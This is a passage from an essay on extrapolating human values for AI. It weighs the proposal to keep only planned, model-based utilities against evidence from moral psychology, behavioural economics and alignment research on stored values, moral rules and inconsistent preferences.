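Extrapolating people's values would be much easier if one could keep the part of the brain with a coherent utility function and drop the others. Yudkowsky distrusted that answer partly because it was so convenient, and imagined someone jumping up to say, "Ha ha! Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" His worry is a reason to check where love and friendship come from, but it isn't evidence that they come from any particular system.

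One reader of the post suggested how such a loss could happen. Natural selection acted on the behaviour that the systems produced together, so the planned values may be too low wherever another system always made up the difference. Suppose planning gives sitting up with a sick friend a value of 5 and the other systems add 15, while a night's sleep gets 10 from planning and nothing from the others. The person stays with the friend, by 20 to 10, but a machine that kept only the planned values would recommend sleep, by 10 to 5.

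Another reader replied that a planner who knows something about brains should be able to predict what the other systems will do. Someone deciding whether to go home can foresee how bad they would feel about leaving and include that in the plan. This reply works only for feelings that people can foresee and count as reasons.

The model-based system also needs goals before it can plan, and one commenter asked where they come from. A later commenter suggested that the Pavlovian system supplies all the original value and that the rest of the brain learns to predict it. If so, the model-based system would have no goals without the Pavlovian system.

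The best answer is to separate goals from the methods of pursuing them, as another commenter did. Hershberger's chicks wanted food but had a bad way of getting it, so someone acting for them could keep the goal and drop the urge to run straight at the cup. Similarly, one reader preferred to extrapolate the model-based and Pavlovian preferences together, perhaps after turning the targets of the Pavlovian responses into goals for planning. But someone would have to decide what those targets are. A chick presumably wants to be near food only to eat it, but a parent may value being near their child for its own sake, and a theory that treated this closeness as only a means would leave out something the parent cares about.

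### Wanting a drink you won't enjoy

People sometimes want things they don't enjoy once they get them. One reader worried that a world built from what people plan and say they want would not be much fun, because some people may get much of their enjoyment from instinctive actions. A commenter replied that, on reflection, people would want their minds redesigned so that they enjoyed getting what they wanted. Another asked why that was better than making them want what they already enjoyed.

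In the discussion's example, Kelly can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes but would find one disgusting. A helper could tell her so, let her learn by trying one, change her sense of taste, remove the desire, or look for a similar drink she would like. Her desire for the milkshake doesn't determine which of these she would prefer.

*Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* proposes that liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside, although it notes that formal research treats wanting and liking as separate systems with different evolutionary origins. If the proposal is right, a stored value is partly a record of past enjoyment. Suppose Kelly has disliked all three pickle milkshakes she has tried but still imagines that the next will be delicious. Her stored value would then predict her enjoyment better than her model-based estimate would, so an analyst who always trusted the model-based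 system would discard the better evidence.

### Can planned values contradict each other?

The hidden utility function is useful only if the model-based system is reasonably consistent. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden review discouraging evidence. In one experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This looks like planning, because they were choosing for the following week and had no snack in front of them to approach. A defender of the model-based utilities could still attribute the inconsistency to a mistaken forecast. Hungry people may overestimate how hungry they will be next week, and correcting that belief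 might make their choices agree.

A false belief is harder to find in an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money, while others received a mug and said whether they would sell it back for those sums. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. The gap seems unreasonable, but neither price is obviously the mistaken one.

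People can also keep contradictory preferences after careful thought. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 percent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

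0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2.5 million)

and the second requires the reverse. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, expressed both preferences and still felt drawn to them after seeing the contradiction. He then redescribed the gambles as lotteries with 100 numbered tickets. In each pair, 89 of the tickets pay the same whichever gamble one takes, so Savage concluded that they should not affect the choice.

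Reflection can therefore remove a contradiction. But Savage held that the person must decide whether to trust their first impression or the theory, which sounds more like creating consistent preferences than discovering ones that already existed.

### Moral rules as stored values

One commenter on Muehlhauser's post feared that their moral restraint came entirely from the two systems he proposed to discard. *Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) gives this fear some support by arguing that part of people's aversion to harming others is a model-free value attached to the action itself.

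Most people would divert a runaway trolley onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five. Only a small minority would push someone off a footbridge to stop it, although this also kills one to save five. Planning favours the sacrifice in both cases if each life counts equally. According to Cushman, people judge the cases differently because pushing people, unlike flipping a switch, has usually led to distress and punishment since childhood, and so has acquired a negative stored value.

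The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which volunteers pretended to cause harm, for example by firing a fake gun at someone or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted more, which is a sign of aversion, than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that did not look harmful. If they had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should also have had more effect than the harmless movements, but it did not.

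Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) connected this aversion to moral judgement. They asked people how upset they would be by doing things that look harmful but aren't, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by witnessing injuries, such as a footballer breaking a leg. People who disliked the actions more were much more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when the two tests were two years apart. Dislike of witnessing the injuries predicted their judgements weakly or not at all.

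Cushman's theory could also explain why most people think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote. The brain circuits for model-free learning mainly attach value to actions, so doing nothing would not trigger the same aversion. In a brain-scanning study, people who condemned harmful omissions more strongly had more activity in regions involved in deliberate control. The researchers found no such relationship for harmful actions.

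These results suggest that the action itself carries a value, but they don't show where that value came from. Presumably few of the students who fired the fake gun had ever shot anyone. They could have learned the aversion from films or from being told about shootings, and Cushman cites evidence that such learning occurs. Some of the aversion could also be innate, as Cushman accepts is probably true of the aversion to sibling incest. *Models of morality* argues that rule-based moral judgements probably come from interactions between systems, including the Pavlovian one. Either way, this is a problem for Muehlhauser's proposal, because it would discard both Pavlovian and model-free values.

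A defender of the model-based utilities could reply that some of these aversions are false alarms. A prop gun hurts nobody, so the actor who hesitates to fire it resembles the rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants. Planning can also give weight to other people's lives, the law and one's reputation, as Cushman notes, so a machine that ignored the stored aversion would not have to conclude that killing is fine.

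But it would have to rely on calculation where a rule might work better. Pushing the man kills one person for certain and saves five only if his body stops the trolley. If p is the probability that it does, the expected number of lives saved is

5p − 1

which is positive only when p is above 20 percent. Someone who feels 90 percent sure in such situations, but is right 10 percent of the time, would do less harm by following a rule against pushing people. Cushman makes the general point that stored values compress a lot of experience into a simple policy, and that this can justify moral rules even by their results. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* similarly suggests that making harm avoidance automatic may be socially useful, since harming others is typically prohibited.

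Recent experiments make it less likely that dropping stored values would mean dropping moral rules altogether. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) gave people 13 realistic dilemmas and told them the outcome of each decision. For one group, breaking a moral rule for the greater good always turned out well. In the first experiment, the share of this group who broke the rule rose from 52 to 68 percent between the first dilemma and the last. For the other group, following the rule always turned out well, and the share who broke it fell from 56 to 44 percent.

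Maier and colleagues built on Cushman's theory, but found that most of this learning looked model-based. In the second experiment, models that learn how likely a decision is to turn out well best fit about four in five people in each group. The experience did not significantly change how people felt about imagined actions such as firing a prop gun, which was the measure of model-free value.

People can evidently come to trust a rule because they expect good results from it. A machine that kept only planned values would keep such rules, but it could lose those that people follow because the forbidden act itself feels wrong. Thirteen decisions in one sitting can't show how many of a person's lifelong moral convictions are of each kind. Cushman points out in *From moral concern to moral constraint* that morality often feels like an absolute constraint, unlike ordinary personal concerns. The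 weighted sum of planned and stored values doesn't capture this, because a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite aversion.

### Which choices should an analyst ignore?

Economists have a similar dispute about how to judge whether a policy makes people better off when their choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel don't assume that a true utility function lies behind the choices. In their basic rule, x is better than y for a person if the person never chooses y when x is available. Suppose a cafeteria customer takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, but never takes a stale sandwich when either is on offer. The rule ranks both cake and fruit above the sandwich, but doesn't rank cake against fruit. It never ranks a chosen option below an available alternative, and its rankings never form a cycle, but it may leave many pairs of options unranked.

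To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to drop "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood the options. If someone chooses x after hearing about the options, but y after getting part of the information in writing in a dark room, the analyst should use the choice of x. Similarly, American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left. They don't want to be hit, so the analyst can drop that choice too.

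Neuroscience can provide evidence of such failures. Bernheim and Rangel argue that repeated use of an addictive drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They would therefore disregard choices made near those cues and rely on other choices, such as commitments made in advance.

This is a narrower use of neuroscience than Muehlhauser and Helm's, because the analyst needs evidence that the person misprocessed information and can't drop a choice just because it came from a system that uses less computation. The analyst could plausibly drop the choice to press the lever for food that now causes illness, since the stored value doesn't reflect a fact the person knows. Staying on the sofa on Friday probably wouldn't qualify, because the person knows what the class and the sofa are like. The analyst would then count both choices and not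 rank one above the other.

Infante and colleagues doubt that removing errors would reveal a complete set of preferences. They accept that some mistakes are clear, such as paying more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing. For harder cases, they imagine Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit by taking whichever is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not show which is better for him overall. If they don't, he makes no error by taking the more prominent one, as Joe does.

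In their view, economists who expect SuperReasoner to have a fixed preference assume that an "inner rational agent" exists. Dividing the mind into automatic and reflective systems doesn't supply one. The reflective system evolved later and may serve mainly to help the automatic one with difficult problems, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself. The same objection applies to a model-based system whose goals come from elsewhere in the brain.

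*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2023) defends correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. The defence relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how well they reason. An analyst could then look for preferences that fit together without claiming that a perfect reasoner in the person's head already holds them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but the analyst still wouldn't know what to do about Joe, because always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are equally coherent.

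### From what people want to what they should want

Vladimir Nesov made a more general objection in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. Every model of human choice is a simplification, and one that describes people well may still be a poor guide to what they ought to choose. Even a perfect measurement of the model-based system's utilities would establish only a fact about brains, and we would still need an argument for acting on it. That argument would have to come from the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative.

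Muehlhauser partly agreed. Extrapolation would mean rejecting most of what all three systems currently produce. The exact starting point would then matter less, but the result would depend mostly on a correction step that nobody knows how to carry out. One commenter called that step "magic that can't work". Muehlhauser mentioned another possibility, having a machine simulate some people and let them reason about their preferences for a million subjective years, but thought this might not make sense either. Muehlhauser was not sure that the discovery of three valuation systems would be relevant at all.

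In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the assumption that preferences adequately measure what people value. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. A tenant might care about living near a sick parent and about taking a job in another city, but have no rate for trading one against the other. An algorithm that inferred such a rate from earlier choices would be inventing it. Expected utility theory can't supply the rate, and it doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from cruel ones.

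Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have each AI system follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. Utility learning would still be needed, because a good assistant has to find out what its user wants. They accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. Choosing between the bus and a bicycle is probably such a task, but deciding whether to move away from a sick parent probably isn't. An assistant could help more with that decision by laying out the reasons on each side than by estimating the answer from the tenant's past behaviour.
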